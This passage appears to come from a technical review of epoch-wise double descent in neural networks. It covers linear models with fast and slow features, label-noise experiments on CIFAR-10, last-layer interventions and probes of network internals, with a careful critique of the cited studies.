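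The theorem guarantees the formula's accuracy only when there are few features relative to examples. Its bound on the error also grows with the square of the ratio between the fastest and slowest learning speeds. In the worked example, the ratio is 44 and its square is nearly 2,000. Double descent requires a clear gap between these speeds, so the guarantee is weakest for the data that can produce double descent.

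### Removing the peak by changing the step sizes

If the peak arises because the two U-shaped curves reach their minima at different times, giving each feature its own step size can remove it by aligning the minima. A curve's minimum value, s²θ²v/(s²θ² + v), does not depend on the step size, so shifting the minimum in time does not raise it. In the example with v = 2, raising the slow feature's step size from 0.05 to about 2.2 puts both minima at step 15. The peak disappears, and the lowest loss falls from 3.06 to 2.12 because training can now stop when both curves are at their minima.

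In a neural network, the step size can be set for each layer but not for each feature. Heckel and Yilmaz first tried layer-wise step sizes on a two-layer network. They proved an upper bound on its test loss that is again made up of falling and rising terms, provided the network is very wide (the required width grows with the tenth power of the number of examples). A bump in an upper bound does not prove a bump in the loss, so their experiment is better evidence. With the same step size in both layers, the network learned its second layer faster and showed double descent. A smaller step size for the second layer removed the peak and lowered the best loss. The labels had no added noise, so an epoch-wise peak can occur without label noise, at least on artificial data.

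They then turned to the networks of Nakkiran and colleagues, trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. The five-layer CNN has four convolutional layers and a final fully connected layer. To see which layers would learn faster, they calculated how strongly the network's outputs respond to small changes in each layer's parameters at the start of training. The strongest responses were mostly to changes in the last layer. When they gave that layer a smaller step size than the others, the peak in test error disappeared and the lowest test error fell. In a ResNet18, reducing the step size for the later half of the layers had a similar effect on the peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) counts such layer-wise learning rates among the useful methods inspired by research on double descent.

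This is decent evidence that the relative speed of the layers matters. If slowing the last layer had merely delayed the interpolation threshold, the peak should have come later, and there would be no particular reason for the best test error to improve. But a smaller step size in the last layer probably also changes how the network memorises wrong labels. A defender of effective model complexity could reply that slowing the last layer creates a different training procedure with a different critical interval. The experiments also show only that layers learn at different speeds, not which features of the photographs the network learns quickly or slowly.

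Dubost, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Double Descent Optimization Pattern and Aliasing*, found that a higher learning rate can hide a double descent without removing it. Aliasing occurs when measurements are too far apart to catch a rapid change, so a brief peak can fall between two of them. Heckel and Yilmaz lowered step sizes, so aliasing is an unlikely explanation of their result, but anyone who makes a peak disappear by speeding up the slow layers would have to rule it out.

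Their measurements of bias and variance in the CNN only partly support the linear account. The variance rose throughout training, as the formula predicts, but the bias fell, rose and fell again. In the linear formula, every bias term shrinks at every step, so the total bias can never rise, and the peak comes entirely from variance growing faster than bias falls. The rise in the CNN's bias must therefore come from some additional mechanism.

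### When slow features act as noise

The formula assumes many more examples than features, which is rarely true of neural networks. Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, dropped this assumption. They studied a linear model in which the numbers of features and examples are both very large and have a fixed ratio. The features again fall into a fast and a slow group, and κ denotes the ratio of their scales. Using a method from statistical physics, they derived an approximate test loss at every moment of training from two numbers:

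$$L(t)=\tfrac12\big(1+Q(t)-2R(t)\big)$$

R measures how well the learned weights line up with the true ones, and Q measures how large the learned weights are, both adjusted for the features' scales. Learning a real pattern raises R and lowers the loss, but fitting chance patterns in the training set raises Q without a matching rise in R, which raises the loss. During a double descent, R grows as the model learns the fast features, then Q grows too large, and much later R grows again as the model learns the slow features.

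Pezeshki and colleagues mostly illustrate the model with κ = 100 and describe the fast features as learning 100 times faster. But their equations, like Heckel and Yilmaz's, multiply training time by the square of the scale, so the ratio of speeds should be 10,000. With κ = 100,000, the slow features learn so slowly that the second descent does not occur in any practical run, and the curve looks like ordinary overfitting.

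With fewer examples per feature, a peak no longer needs noisy labels. Bodin and Macris (2022), in *Gradient flow in the gaussian covariate model*, give a formula that shows why. It describes a fully trained linear regression that leaves out some of the relevant features. If there are k examples for each feature that the model does use, and k is greater than 1, the test loss is

$$\frac{k}{k-1}\,(\sigma^2+\text{variance due to the missing features})$$

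The missing features affect the labels in a way the model cannot account for, so they act like noise. Early in training, slow features are effectively missing. The fast weights therefore overfit to the slow features' influence on the labels, even when every label is correct. This doubles the loss if k is 2, and the loss grows without limit as k approaches 1. When the model learns the slow features, this apparent noise disappears and the loss falls again.

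The fast features have their own interpolation threshold, where their number equals the number of examples, and overfitting on these features is worst near it. Interpolation and different learning speeds can therefore both contribute to the same peak, so evidence that a model learns some features slowly does not rule out a threshold effect.

In Pezeshki and colleagues' approximation, the weight decay strength λ enters only through the sum λ + 1/(ηt), so weight decay acts much like stopping training at around step 1/(ηλ). Strong weight decay keeps the model from overfitting the fast features. Moderate weight decay allows that overfitting but prevents the model from learning the slow features, which leaves a U-shaped test loss curve. With weak weight decay, the model overfits the fast features and then learns the slow ones, which produces double descent in the test loss.

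They compared this with a ResNet18 of standard width, trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% label noise for 1,000 epochs at many strengths of weight decay, averaging over 50 random seeds. The network's test error followed the same progression. The match is only qualitative, because the linear model's loss is squared error and the network's is the share of wrong answers. They varied weight decay and training time but kept the network and training set fixed, so the experiment doesn't show how the peak moves with model or data size. It helps explain why the five-layer CNNs of Nakkiran and colleagues kept their peak despite weight decay, which may have been too weak to keep them from learning the slow features.

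### What a second layer adds

In ordinary linear regression, a feature's speed depends only on how much it varies. Olmin and Lindsten asked what changes when a linear network has two layers, so that each effective weight z is a product of one weight from each layer. They chose starting values that allow each z to develop independently of the others. Under gradient descent with very small steps, it then follows

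$$\frac{dz}{dt}=\sqrt{\gamma^2+4\eta^2z^2}\,\,(c-\lambda z)$$

Here λ is the feature's variance (not the strength of weight decay), c is its covariance with the label, and γ depends on how unequal the two layers are at the start. If only one layer trains, η is zero and the equation reduces to ordinary linear regression, with a speed set by λ. If the layers start out balanced, γ is zero and the speed near the end of learning depends on c. A feature can then be slow because its covariance with the label is small, even if its variance is large.

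Each weight's contribution to the test loss still has at most one minimum, so a double descent again requires at least two of them. In the one-layer model, it can happen in only one way. The first weight's overfitting has to begin to level off while the second is still improving. Olmin and Lindsten express this as a condition on ρ, the fraction by which training to the end overshoots the true weight. For two weights that start at zero under the same conditions, the requirement is

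$$\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{\rho_1}\right)\le\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_2}\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{\rho_2}\right)$$

In the simulations, the fast weights have ρ = 0.5 and the slow ones ρ = 0.8. With those values, test loss can peak only if the fast feature has at least 6.2 times the variance of the slow one, but a larger ratio doesn't guarantee a peak.

A model with two layers can produce double descent in a second way. When both layers start with small weights, each slows the other's growth, so their product hardly grows at first. The test loss for a feature then stays on a plateau before dropping quickly. Double descent can therefore occur when the model learns the second feature only after it has started to overfit the first. In simulations with ten weights, making the features' variances unequal produced double descent in every version of the model, while making their links to the label unequal did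 so only when both layers were trained.

In the one-layer example, the slow feature improves from the first step, and the peak's position depends on when the fast feature's overfitting weakens enough. On the second route, the peak's position may instead depend on when the slow feature leaves its plateau, which depends on the size of the starting weights. The approximation for t_peak doesn't cover that case, so its prediction about more data may not hold there. Olmin and Lindsten varied the properties of the features but not the number of examples, which they assume is large enough for the training set to reflect the features' true variances.

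### More than two speeds

A model can learn features at more than two speeds. Bodin and Macris solved the linear case exactly for very large models and found that features at several well-separated scales can produce several epoch-wise peaks. In their example with three scales and noise-free labels, the test loss had several descents over time when the number of examples equalled the number of features. Their theory also matched the measured curves of a linear model trained to tell even from odd MNIST digits, including how the peak emerged over time.

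Their unit of time differs from Heckel and Yilmaz's. They multiply the gradient by the number of examples, so it is a sum over the training set rather than an average. With plenty of data, doubling the number of examples then roughly doubles the speed at which every feature is learned. A peak that stays at the same step with the averaged gradient therefore occurs in about half the time with the summed gradient, although the training path is the same.

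Different speeds can also come from mixing different kinds of examples. Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob (2026), in *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data*, combined groups of examples whose inputs had very different scales, as might happen if two hospitals recorded the same measurements in different units. They fitted linear random-feature models to the correctly labelled mixture. With two groups, the test loss had one peak where the number of random features equalled the size of the larger-scale group, and another where it equalled the total number of examples. Four groups of 50, 100, 200 and 250 examples, in order of decreasing scale, gave peaks at 50, 150, 350 and 600 features. Rescaling part of MNIST or CIFAR-10 also produced the extra peak.

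These peaks appear as model size varies. Each model was fitted directly, without a training run, so the results don't show when a peak would occur during training. The effect of adding data depends on which data is added. With two groups, adding examples to the larger-scale group moves both peaks towards larger models, while adding them to the other group moves only the second peak. If something similar holds over training time, enlarging a training set without keeping the same mixture could shift the peak for reasons that have little to do with the number of examples.

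*Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) describes networks that sorted simulated collisions into four classes, one for a hypothetical new particle and three for background processes. Large networks showed no epoch-wise double descent in test loss when trained on 800,000 collisions divided evenly among the classes, but they did when trained on 7 million collisions in the unequal proportions of the full simulation. The paper suggests that the class imbalance may have changed how fast the networks learned individual features. That is plausible, but the second training set was also almost nine times as large, so the comparison does not separate the effect of class imbalance from that of dataset size.

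## Image classifiers with measured amounts of label noise

Nakkiran and colleagues found an epoch-wise peak for ResNets on CIFAR-10 with 10% or more label noise and no peak without added noise, but they reported no epoch-wise results in between. In *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, Cory Stephenson and Tyler Lee tested small amounts of noise in that range. In their wide networks, a peak first appeared at about 2.5% noise. Training to the end was best at somewhat higher levels, but stopping at the first minimum was best at 10%. They also found two ways to remove the peak and regard one as a counterexample to the effective model complexity hypothesis.

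### A linear model with noise in the fast directions

Stephenson and Lee started from a linear model whose test loss has an exact formula. Its inputs have D random features with equal variance, and the true label is a weighted sum of them. The model learns the weights from N examples by full-batch gradient descent on the squared error.

In any finite training set, chance makes the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. The amount of variation in a direction, x, averages 1, and the model learns a direction with twice the x about twice as fast. The spread of x depends on λ = D/N, the ratio of features to examples. When λ = 1, x ranges from 0 to 4, so the model learns some directions extremely slowly.

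The labels contain noise of variance σ², but only in the fast directions, where x is at least 1. With a learning rate of γ, a direction contributes the following amount to the test loss on clean labels after t steps:

$$r^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{x}(1-r)^2\ \text{ if } x\ge 1,\qquad r^2\ \text{ if } x<1,\qquad\text{where } r=(1-\gamma x)^t$$

Here r is the share of the weight that the model still has to learn, and the test loss is the average over all directions. Each fast direction gives a U-shaped curve like those in Heckel and Yilmaz's regression. A slow direction has no noise to fit, so its error only falls.

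The peak depends on which directions contain the noise. With the same noise in every direction, the term σ²/x would be largest in the slowest directions. The model would then overfit those directions late in training, when the second descent should occur. Stephenson and Lee report that uniform noise never produces an epoch-wise peak in this model. Uniform noise produced a peak for Heckel and Yilmaz because their slow feature also varied little in the test data, so errors in its weight added less to the test loss.

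Bodin and Macris (2021), in *Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents*, also found an epoch-wise peak with uniform noise, in this case a long bump in a random-feature model. Noise confined to the fast directions can therefore produce a peak, but it is not required in general. Stephenson and Lee defend assuming such noise by arguing informally that random relabelling does not affect all directions equally. That may be right, but it does not show that the noise leaves the slow directions unaffected.

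### Four outcomes

The linear model's test loss can behave in four ways, depending on σ² and λ. It may fall throughout training, or it may fall, rise and then level off, in which case early stopping is best. The other two outcomes are double descents, in which the loss ends either below its first minimum, so training to the end is best, or above it, so early stopping is best.

The table below applies the formula at λ = 1 with a learning rate of 0.01. The loss starts at 1, and the step numbers are rounded. Stephenson and Lee did not publish these values.

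| Noise variance σ² | First minimum | First peak | Loss at the end | Best place to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | none | none | 0.33 | the end |
| 2 | step 70 (loss 0.66) | step 150 (loss 0.67) | 0.44 | the end |
| 3 | step 40 (loss 0.74) | step 230 (loss 0.87) | 0.65 | the end |
| 4 | step 30 (loss 0.79) | step 270 (loss 1.08) | 0.87 | the first minimum |

At λ = 1, the bump appears once σ² exceeds about 1.8, and early stopping becomes the better choice above about 3.5. As σ² rises from 2 to 4, with the model, number of examples and learning rate fixed, the first minimum moves from step 70 to step 30 and the peak from step 150 to step 270.

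Far from λ = 1, the peak disappears. With 100 times as many examples as features, x ranges from 0.81 to 1.21, so there are no slow directions to produce a second descent. With at least four times as many features as examples, every direction in which the training inputs vary has an x of at least 1, so all the directions that the model can learn are noisy. Stephenson and Lee mapped which values of λ produce a peak, but they did not report how its timing changes with λ.

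### The noise sweep on CIFAR-10

To test these predictions, Stephenson and Lee trained ResNet18s with SGD at four widths (4, 32, 64 and 92, where 64 is standard) and with label noise between 0 and 10%. They used the training settings of Nakkiran and colleagues and averaged the test error over 10 random seeds. Each seed determined both the starting weights and which images got a random label, so the spread between runs partly reflects which images were relabelled.

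Without added noise, test error fell throughout training at every width. Networks of width 4 and 32 had little or no double descent at any noise level. At widths 64 and 92, a small peak began to appear at 2.5% noise (about 1,250 of the 50,000 labels), but it was no larger than the random jitter in test error. Above 2.5%, the peak was strong. The 2.5% threshold is approximate because the jitter would have hidden a smaller peak.

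The linear model also predicts that very large networks have no peak. Stephenson and Lee did not see the peak disappear at any width. They suggest that their networks may have been too small, because data augmentation and redundant parameters make a network effectively smaller than its parameter count.

They left out CIFAR-100 because its original labels are much more ambiguous than those of CIFAR-10, which would make small amounts of noise harder to measure. But Nakkiran and colleagues found no epoch-wise peak on CIFAR-100 without added noise, though one might expect a peak if natural labelling mistakes acted like added noise. People tend to confuse classes that look alike, and a network may learn such mistakes quite differently from random ones.

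In this experiment, Stephenson and Lee held the training set fixed and varied label noise and network width. They reported whether a peak occurred and whether test error was lower at its first minimum or at the end of training. They did not report the epoch of the peak or the minimum, so we can't tell from these results whether the peak comes earlier in wider networks.

### When training to the end is best

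A simple early-stopping rule would usually end a run near the first minimum in test error. In the sweep, this was the wrong choice at 2.5% to 5% noise for width 64 and 2.5% to 7.5% for width 92, because test error was lowest at the end of training. At 10% noise, both widths still had a strong peak, but test error did not fall back to its first minimum during the second descent.

The upper limit of this range does not hold for every network trained on CIFAR-10. At the same 10% noise, some of Nakkiran and colleagues' networks ended below their first minimum. They trained their ResNets with Adam instead of SGD, which may explain the difference. *Instance-dependent Early Stopping* (2025) defines epoch-wise double descent more narrowly, as a pattern in which the final performance is better than the first optimum, usually with little label noise. Stephenson and Lee's curves at 10% noise would not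 meet that definition.

More recent experiments suggest that large networks may not need early stopping even with a lot of noise. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,600 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images and 1,400 images of cars randomly labelled cat or dog. They measured test error on cats and dogs only. Small or shallow networks got worse as they memorised the cars. Larger and deeper ones reached their lowest test error after fitting every random label. The result was similar when the randomly labelled images were also cats and dogs. About half of those labels would be right by chance, so roughly 10% of all labels were wrong, the level at which Stephenson and Lee found early stopping best.

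The two experiments differ in the number of classes, the size of the training set and the loss, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Both suggest that larger networks can tolerate more label noise before early stopping gives better results. In Stephenson and Lee's sweep, training to the end was best at up to 5% noise for width 64 and up to 7.5% for width 92.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also derived an exact limit for kernel methods, which predict a label from the similarity of an input to each training example. A fraction ε of the labels is random and the others follow a linear rule. An angle γ (not a learning rate here) describes how strongly the kernel favours the linear rule over memorising individual examples. Early stopping helps only if ε exceeds

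$$\varepsilon_c=1-\sqrt{\pi/2}\,\sin\gamma$$

For γ = 36°, the limit is about 26%. The number of examples does not change this limit, only how much early stopping helps. For that kernel, early stopping lowers test error by at most about half a percentage point over most of the plotted range. The formula concerns only whether the best test error comes before the end of training, and does not require a double descent. It still shows that such a limit can depend on the model and not on the amount of data.

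### Removing the fine detail from the images

If slow but informative features cause the second descent, removing them from the data should remove the double descent. Stephenson and Lee tried this with principal components, which are the patterns that account for most of the variation between images. The largest components of CIFAR-10 are broad patches of light and colour, and the smaller ones contain finer detail. They rebuilt the training images from only the largest components, left the test images unchanged and trained ResNet18s on the result. (The text gives the label noise as 10% and the caption of the figure gives 20%.)

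Removing more components shrank the peak, which vanished when only the 100 largest of the 3,072 were left. Those 100 account for 90% of the variance. Test error rose considerably, as one would expect if the missing detail was useful, but part of the rise may simply be because the networks trained on blurred images and were tested on sharp ones.

The networks could still fit the blurred training images, including those with wrong labels, so they crossed the interpolation threshold without a peak in test error. This is hard to explain if crossing the threshold causes the peak. The link to slow features is weaker because, although small components are slow to learn in a linear model of the pixels, a deep network builds its own features and may learn some fine detail early.

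Evidence from individual images also supports the idea of slow features. *Forget Me Not* (2025) reports that test accuracy dips while the network memorises wrong labels, but that most of the training data learned late in training has correct labels. The test images the network newly got right during the second rise in accuracy were often not ones it had forgotten during the dip. If the second descent only repaired the damage from overfitting, they should mostly have been images it had forgotten.

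### Replacing the last layer

The other intervention leaves the images alone. A ResNet18 of standard width turns each image into 512 numbers, and its last layer combines them into a score for each class. Stephenson and Lee trained the whole network for t epochs and then replaced the last layer with the weights that it would reach if it alone trained to the end. These weights have a formula:

$$W=Y\Phi^\top(\Phi\Phi^\top)^{+}$$

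The matrix Φ contains the 512 numbers for every training image. In Y, each image has the value 9 for its labelled class and −1 for the other nine. The plus sign denotes the pseudoinverse, a generalised matrix inverse. This is a least-squares fit to the training labels, including the wrong ones. It is exact for an approximation of the usual classification loss that assumes the network's predictions stay close to uniform.

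The networks with a replaced last layer had no epoch-wise peak at any noise level tested, from 0 to 40%. Their test error was lower than that of ordinarily trained networks when the labels were noisy, and about equal when they were clean. Unlike removing fine detail, this method therefore does not reduce accuracy.

Stephenson and Lee reasoned that the early layers settle quickly while the last ones keep memorising noise, so computing the last layer's final weights in one step should prevent double descent by removing this difference in timing. But the replacement may instead work because the formula sets only 512 weights per class to fit 50,000 labels. It cannot memorise many random labels unless the earlier layers have already separated the mislabelled images from the others, so it averages out much of the noise. Ordinary training with a classification loss can keep increasing the last layer's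 weights to fit the remaining mistakes.

This would also explain why Heckel and Yilmaz could remove the peak by training the last layer more slowly, which looks like the opposite change. Both changes keep the last layer from fitting wrong labels midway through training.

Chou and colleagues later found something similar in ResNet18s trained with Adam on noisy labels. At many points in training, they fitted a new, regularised linear classifier to the features entering the last layer. It was more accurate on clean labels than the network's own last layer, and its accuracy levelled off while the network's fell. Much of the rise in test error therefore seems to come from how the last layer uses the features, although other measures suggest that the features also got worse.

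### Is this a counterexample?

Under the effective model complexity hypothesis, the peak occurs where a training procedure can just fit the training set. Training for t epochs and then replacing the last layer is also a training procedure, and its complexity grows with t. Stephenson and Lee write that this procedure can eventually fit more samples than the training set contains, yet its test error has no peak. They conclude that it is, strictly speaking, a counterexample. They see the minimum noise level as further evidence against the hypothesis, because they take the hypothesis to imply double descent at every noise level.

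A defender of the hypothesis could reply that it allows a peak near the threshold but does not require one. They could also point out that the comparison shows the modified networks' test error but not when those networks cross the threshold. Networks with a least-squares last layer could fit the noisy labels much later than in ordinary training, or only gradually, and the peak might then be too spread out to see.

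The minimum noise level at which test error rises does little to distinguish the two accounts. Test error rises only if the harm from fitting wrong labels outweighs the benefit of what the network is still learning. With very few wrong labels, the harm will be too small, whether it comes from a threshold or from fast features. However, Nakkiran and colleagues often saw test error level off near the threshold when there was no label noise, and this plateau grew into a peak as they added noise.

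The last-layer experiment refutes a stronger claim, that a peak must occur whenever longer training takes a network across the threshold. It does not refute the weaker claim, but that claim cannot predict which training procedures will have a peak. Stephenson and Lee's alternative predicts more, since it led them to both interventions. But their linear model produces a peak only near λ = 1, which is its own interpolation threshold, so their explanation still involves the threshold.

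### Particle collisions with two class mixes

Properties of a dataset other than noise can also create or remove a peak. *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data*, by Matthias Vigl and Lukas Heinrich, reports a peak with 7 million collisions divided unevenly among classes, but not with 800,000 divided evenly. Either the class balance or the amount of data could be responsible.

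In the regression of Heckel and Yilmaz, more data shrinks the bump and eventually removes it. Extra data alone would therefore be expected to have the opposite effect, which is one reason to suspect the class balance. But the number of updates per epoch also changed. Vigl and Heinrich used a batch size of 128 throughout, so an epoch is 6,250 steps on the small set and about 54,700 on the large one. A network trained on the small set might need nearly nine times as many epochs to reach the same step, and a run that ended earlier could have missed a late peak.

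Two more sets of runs would settle much of this, one on 800,000 collisions in the natural proportions and one on a balanced set as close as possible to 7 million. If the smaller unbalanced set produced a peak and the larger balanced set did not, the class mix would be the likely cause. All the runs would need enough steps as well as enough epochs.

Vigl and Heinrich also found an epoch-wise peak in a regression task without adding label noise. They trained transformers for up to 4,000 epochs on 40,000 jets, which are sprays of particles, to estimate each jet's momentum from its tracks. The test loss fell, rose and fell again, but it did not fall below its first minimum. Neutral particles leave no tracks, so the tracks do not fully determine the momentum, and this uncertainty may act like label noise. Vigl and Heinrich showed the loss for different model sizes and epochs but, as in the collision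 experiment, did not measure how the timing of the peak changes with the amount of data.

### What a timing study has to hold fixed

An experiment on how data size or model size moves the peak has to hold label noise and class mix constant. If a team enlarges its training set with cheaper, less reliable labels, the added noise could delay the peak, and the team could easily attribute the delay to the amount of data. In the linear model, raising the noise variance from 2 to 3 moves the peak from step 150 to step 230, even if the extra examples have no other effect. If the new labels were cleaner than the old ones, the peak might disappear.

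When the training set changes size, the share and the number of wrong labels cannot both stay fixed. At 5% noise, 10,000 images have about 500 wrong labels and 50,000 have about 2,500. It is better to fix the share, because each added example is then as reliable as the existing ones. Fixing the number at 500 would lower the noise in the larger set to 1%, which is below the levels at which Stephenson and Lee saw a peak. To keep the class mix fixed as well, the smaller set should be a random sample of the larger one, drawn separately from each class.

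The noise level also has to be high enough for every run to have a clear peak. On CIFAR-10, 5% would be safer than 2.5% for networks of width 64 and 92, but even 10% would not be enough to include width 32. If the study measures the time of the return to the first minimum instead of the time of the peak, the noise must not be too high either, because at 10% the wide networks in the sweep never returned to that minimum.

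A peak at epoch 50 in the two interventions would come after a very different amount of training than a peak at epoch 50 in the noise sweep, because the training settings differ. For the interventions, Stephenson and Lee used a batch size of 16, which gives 3,125 steps per epoch instead of 391. They also divided the learning rate by the epoch number, so epochs 11 to 100 together have about the same total learning rate as the first five.

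## What changes inside a network around the peak

A test curve gives only one number at each point in training, so quite different changes inside a network could produce the same peak. Several recent studies have looked inside networks during training to see what changes as the curve rises and falls again. They mostly kept the training set size fixed, so they are better evidence about what causes the peak than about how extra data would move it.

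### Correct labels first, wrong labels later

Networks tend to learn correct labels before wrong ones. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) measured the delay in fully connected networks trained on MNIST digits with Adam, averaging over ten runs. With 20% of the labels wrong, test accuracy was highest around epoch 6, at 97.3%. The networks had memorised a tenth of the wrong labels by epoch 11, half by epoch 18 and nine-tenths by epoch 44. After 200 epochs they had memorised 98%, and test accuracy had fallen to 85.5%.

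The first minimum in test error therefore came before the networks had memorised many wrong labels. The effective model complexity hypothesis, with its usual tolerance of 10% training error, places the threshold only at about epoch 18, when the networks had memorised half of the wrong labels. Baygorrea and Gomes report no second descent in these runs. Learning correct labels first can explain why test error starts to rise, but the second descent needs another cause, or at least more than 200 epochs of training.

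### When the second descent began

Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained networks for much longer. They changed about 30% of the CIFAR-10 labels to a wrong class and trained three fully connected networks on the same training set. The networks had two, four and six hidden layers and roughly 3.7, 9.2 and 14.4 million parameters. All three used Adam, a batch size of 512 (98 steps per epoch) and a learning rate of 0.00001, a tenth of the rate in Nakkiran and colleagues' ResNet experiments. The largest network trained for 100,000 epochs and the other two for a million.

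Only the largest network had a second descent in test loss. For the first 100 epochs, it fitted only the correctly labelled images. Then it began to fit the wrong labels too, and test loss rose to its first peak at about epoch 7,000 (step 686,000). By then the network fitted both groups well, but its loss on the wrong labels was still falling slightly, so the second descent began shortly before memorisation was complete.

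This timing is consistent with the effective model complexity explanation, which allows for some remaining mistakes at the threshold. It is also consistent with the explanation based on fast and slow features, because overfitting may still be happening at the peak.

The two smaller networks are harder to explain. They also learned the correct labels first, and by the end they fitted both groups about as well as the largest network did. But test loss levelled off in the middle network and rose in the smallest, with no second descent in either, although both trained for ten times as many epochs. Fitting the wrong labels is evidently not enough to bring test loss down again. All three networks also have far more parameters than the interpolation threshold of 500,000 that Belkin's rule (examples times classes) would give.

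Kubo and colleagues compare their networks to the small, medium and large ones of Nakkiran and colleagues, but the two sets match only roughly. Kubo's smallest network got worse and the middle one levelled off, while Nakkiran's small networks improved throughout and the medium ones eventually got worse. Nakkiran's curves also showed test error, while Kubo's show test loss, which can rise even when test error does not. Only one of Kubo's three networks had a peak, so the experiment cannot show whether the peak comes earlier in larger networks.

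### Separate paths and one very active unit

To fit both groups, a network has to give different answers to similar images. Kubo and colleagues examined how it does this by comparing activations, the outputs of the units in a layer. For example, they averaged each layer's activations over all the correctly labelled frogs and, separately, over all the mislabelled frogs, then calculated the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 if the units are active in the same proportions.

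In the largest and middle networks, this similarity began to fall around epoch 1,000, when the loss on the wrong labels started to drop steeply. In the smallest network, it began to fall around epoch 30,000 and fell less. The similarity fell most in the layers nearest the output. Kubo and colleagues conclude that a network must separate the two groups sufficiently before a second descent can occur. That may be right, but the middle network separated them about as well as the largest and still had no second descent.

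A second change coincided more closely with the peak. Around epoch 7,000, one unit in the second hidden layer of the largest network became far more active than the others in its layer, eventually by a factor of more than ten. This happened for images of every class, and the unit's response depended on what an image showed rather than on its label. Kubo and colleagues suggest that the unit helps compress the general pattern of the images into a small part of the network, so the rest can memorise wrong labels.

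The smaller networks also developed very active units, just before epoch 1,000,000, but showed no second descent by the end of the run. They may have needed more training to recover, or very active units may be a by-product of long training. Kubo and colleagues did not suppress the unit in the network that recovered. If the recovery depends on that unit, holding its output at an ordinary level from epoch 7,000 onwards should delay or prevent the second descent.

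### The features and the last layer

Chou and colleagues asked whether test accuracy falls because a network's features get worse or because its last layer uses them badly. They trained standard-width ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs with 0%, 10% or 20% label noise, using the same batch size, optimiser and learning rate as Nakkiran and colleagues. At 200 points in training, they examined the 512 numbers that the last layer receives for each image.

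One of their probes was the newly fitted linear classifier that outperformed the network's own last layer. Another, the critical dimension, measures how robustly the features separate the classes. It is roughly the smallest number of dimensions to which the 512 numbers can be randomly projected with a flat boundary still separating two classes at least half the time. A low value means that a few random dimensions are usually enough to tell the classes apart.

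This can change even when the best possible boundary stays equally accurate. Suppose two classes have their centres at −1 and 1 along a useful axis, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A boundary halfway between them is right 97.7% of the time, however widely the classes spread along a second, uninformative axis. If we project the points onto a line at 45 degrees to both axes, the best accuracy using only that projection is 92% when the standard deviation along the uninformative axis is 0.5, but only 58% when it is 5.

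A third probe measures whether images with the same label have similar features. Write φᵢ for the features of image i, and yᵢ for a label vector with 0.9 for the image's class and −0.1 for each of the other nine. If the features stayed fixed and a new last layer learned from zero by gradient descent on the squared error, its loss would at first fall at a rate of

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}(\phi_i\cdot\phi_j)(y_i\cdot y_j)$$

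where n is the number of images. (This assumes equally large classes and features that average zero.) Pairs with the same label add to the sum when their features are similar, and pairs with different labels subtract from it. Chou and colleagues rescale the result so that the overall size of the features does not matter, and call it alignment.

Chou and colleagues describe double descent as a two-stage process. In the first stage, test accuracy fell, the new classifier's accuracy levelled off, the critical dimension rose and alignment fell, all of which suggests that the features were deteriorating. In the second stage, test accuracy recovered, but the features became more aligned with the noisy training labels than with the correct ones. They infer that wrong labels had come to dominate the last layer's updates.

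The first stage plausibly explains the rise in test error. It is harder to see how the second explains the recovery, because a last layer that learns mainly from noise should predict worse. The network may by then have separated the mislabelled images from the others, as Kubo's networks did, so that memorising them does little harm to its predictions on new images. That would also increase alignment with the noisy labels. But this is only a guess, because the two teams studied very different networks.

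The control without label noise had neither double descent nor these warning signs. Removing the noise was an intervention, so this is good evidence that label noise caused both. But the deterioration of the features may not have caused the rise in test error, since noise could have produced each separately.

Chou and colleagues smooth the accuracy curve and date the start of the recovery to the point where smoothed accuracy begins to rise for at least five measurements in a row. Each smoothing window covers 15 measurements, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, and spans a factor of about 1.8 in epochs. This is precise enough to tell the two stages apart, but would blur a small shift in the peak.

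They also regard double descent as a product of a non-standard training recipe. That may be too dismissive, since real-world datasets contain wrong labels too. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2026) cites estimates that 8% to 38.5% of labels in such datasets are wrong. However, human labeling errors are less random than the errors researchers add.

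Ketha and Ramaswamy also changed the last layer, in networks trained with label noise but not specifically to produce double descent. For each class, they replaced the last layer's weights with the main direction of the features of images labeled as that class. In most of their networks, making this change late in training raised test accuracy without further training. The features still contained useful information that the original last layer did not use.

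ResNet18 was an exception. The replacement made it less accurate, especially at lower noise levels, and none of their three kinds of probe did better on its later layers than the network itself. This conflicts with the results of Chou and colleagues, and with Stephenson and Lee's success in replacing the last layer of the same kind of network. The choice of probe probably explains part of the conflict. Chou and colleagues penalised large weights heavily so that their classifier could not easily memorise wrong labels, whereas Ketha and Ramaswamy's ordinary logistic regression lost accuracy along with the network in many cases. Ketha and Ramaswamy also trained differently, stopping at about 99% training accuracy or after 500 epochs. Estimates of how much the features and the last layer each contribute to the rise in test error therefore depend on the method used.

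### Shape and texture

In *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias*, Iwase, Takahashi and colleagues (2025) tested object shape and surface texture as candidates for the fast and slow features that may cause the peak. They took a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise for 1,000 epochs.

After each epoch, the network received pairs of altered photographs that had the same shape but different textures, or the same texture but different shapes. A unit that responds similarly to two images with the same shape probably encodes shape. These responses were used to estimate the shares of units in the last convolutional layer that encode shape, texture or neither.

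Test error reached its first minimum at epoch 12 (about step 4,700) and its first peak at epoch 41 (about step 16,000). The shape share fell and rose with test error, while the texture share moved in the opposite direction.

| Epochs | Test error | Correlation with shape share | Correlation with texture share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–12 | falls | 0.90 | −0.83 |
| 12–41 | rises | 0.77 | −0.80 |
| 41–1,000 | falls again | −0.03 | 0.12 |

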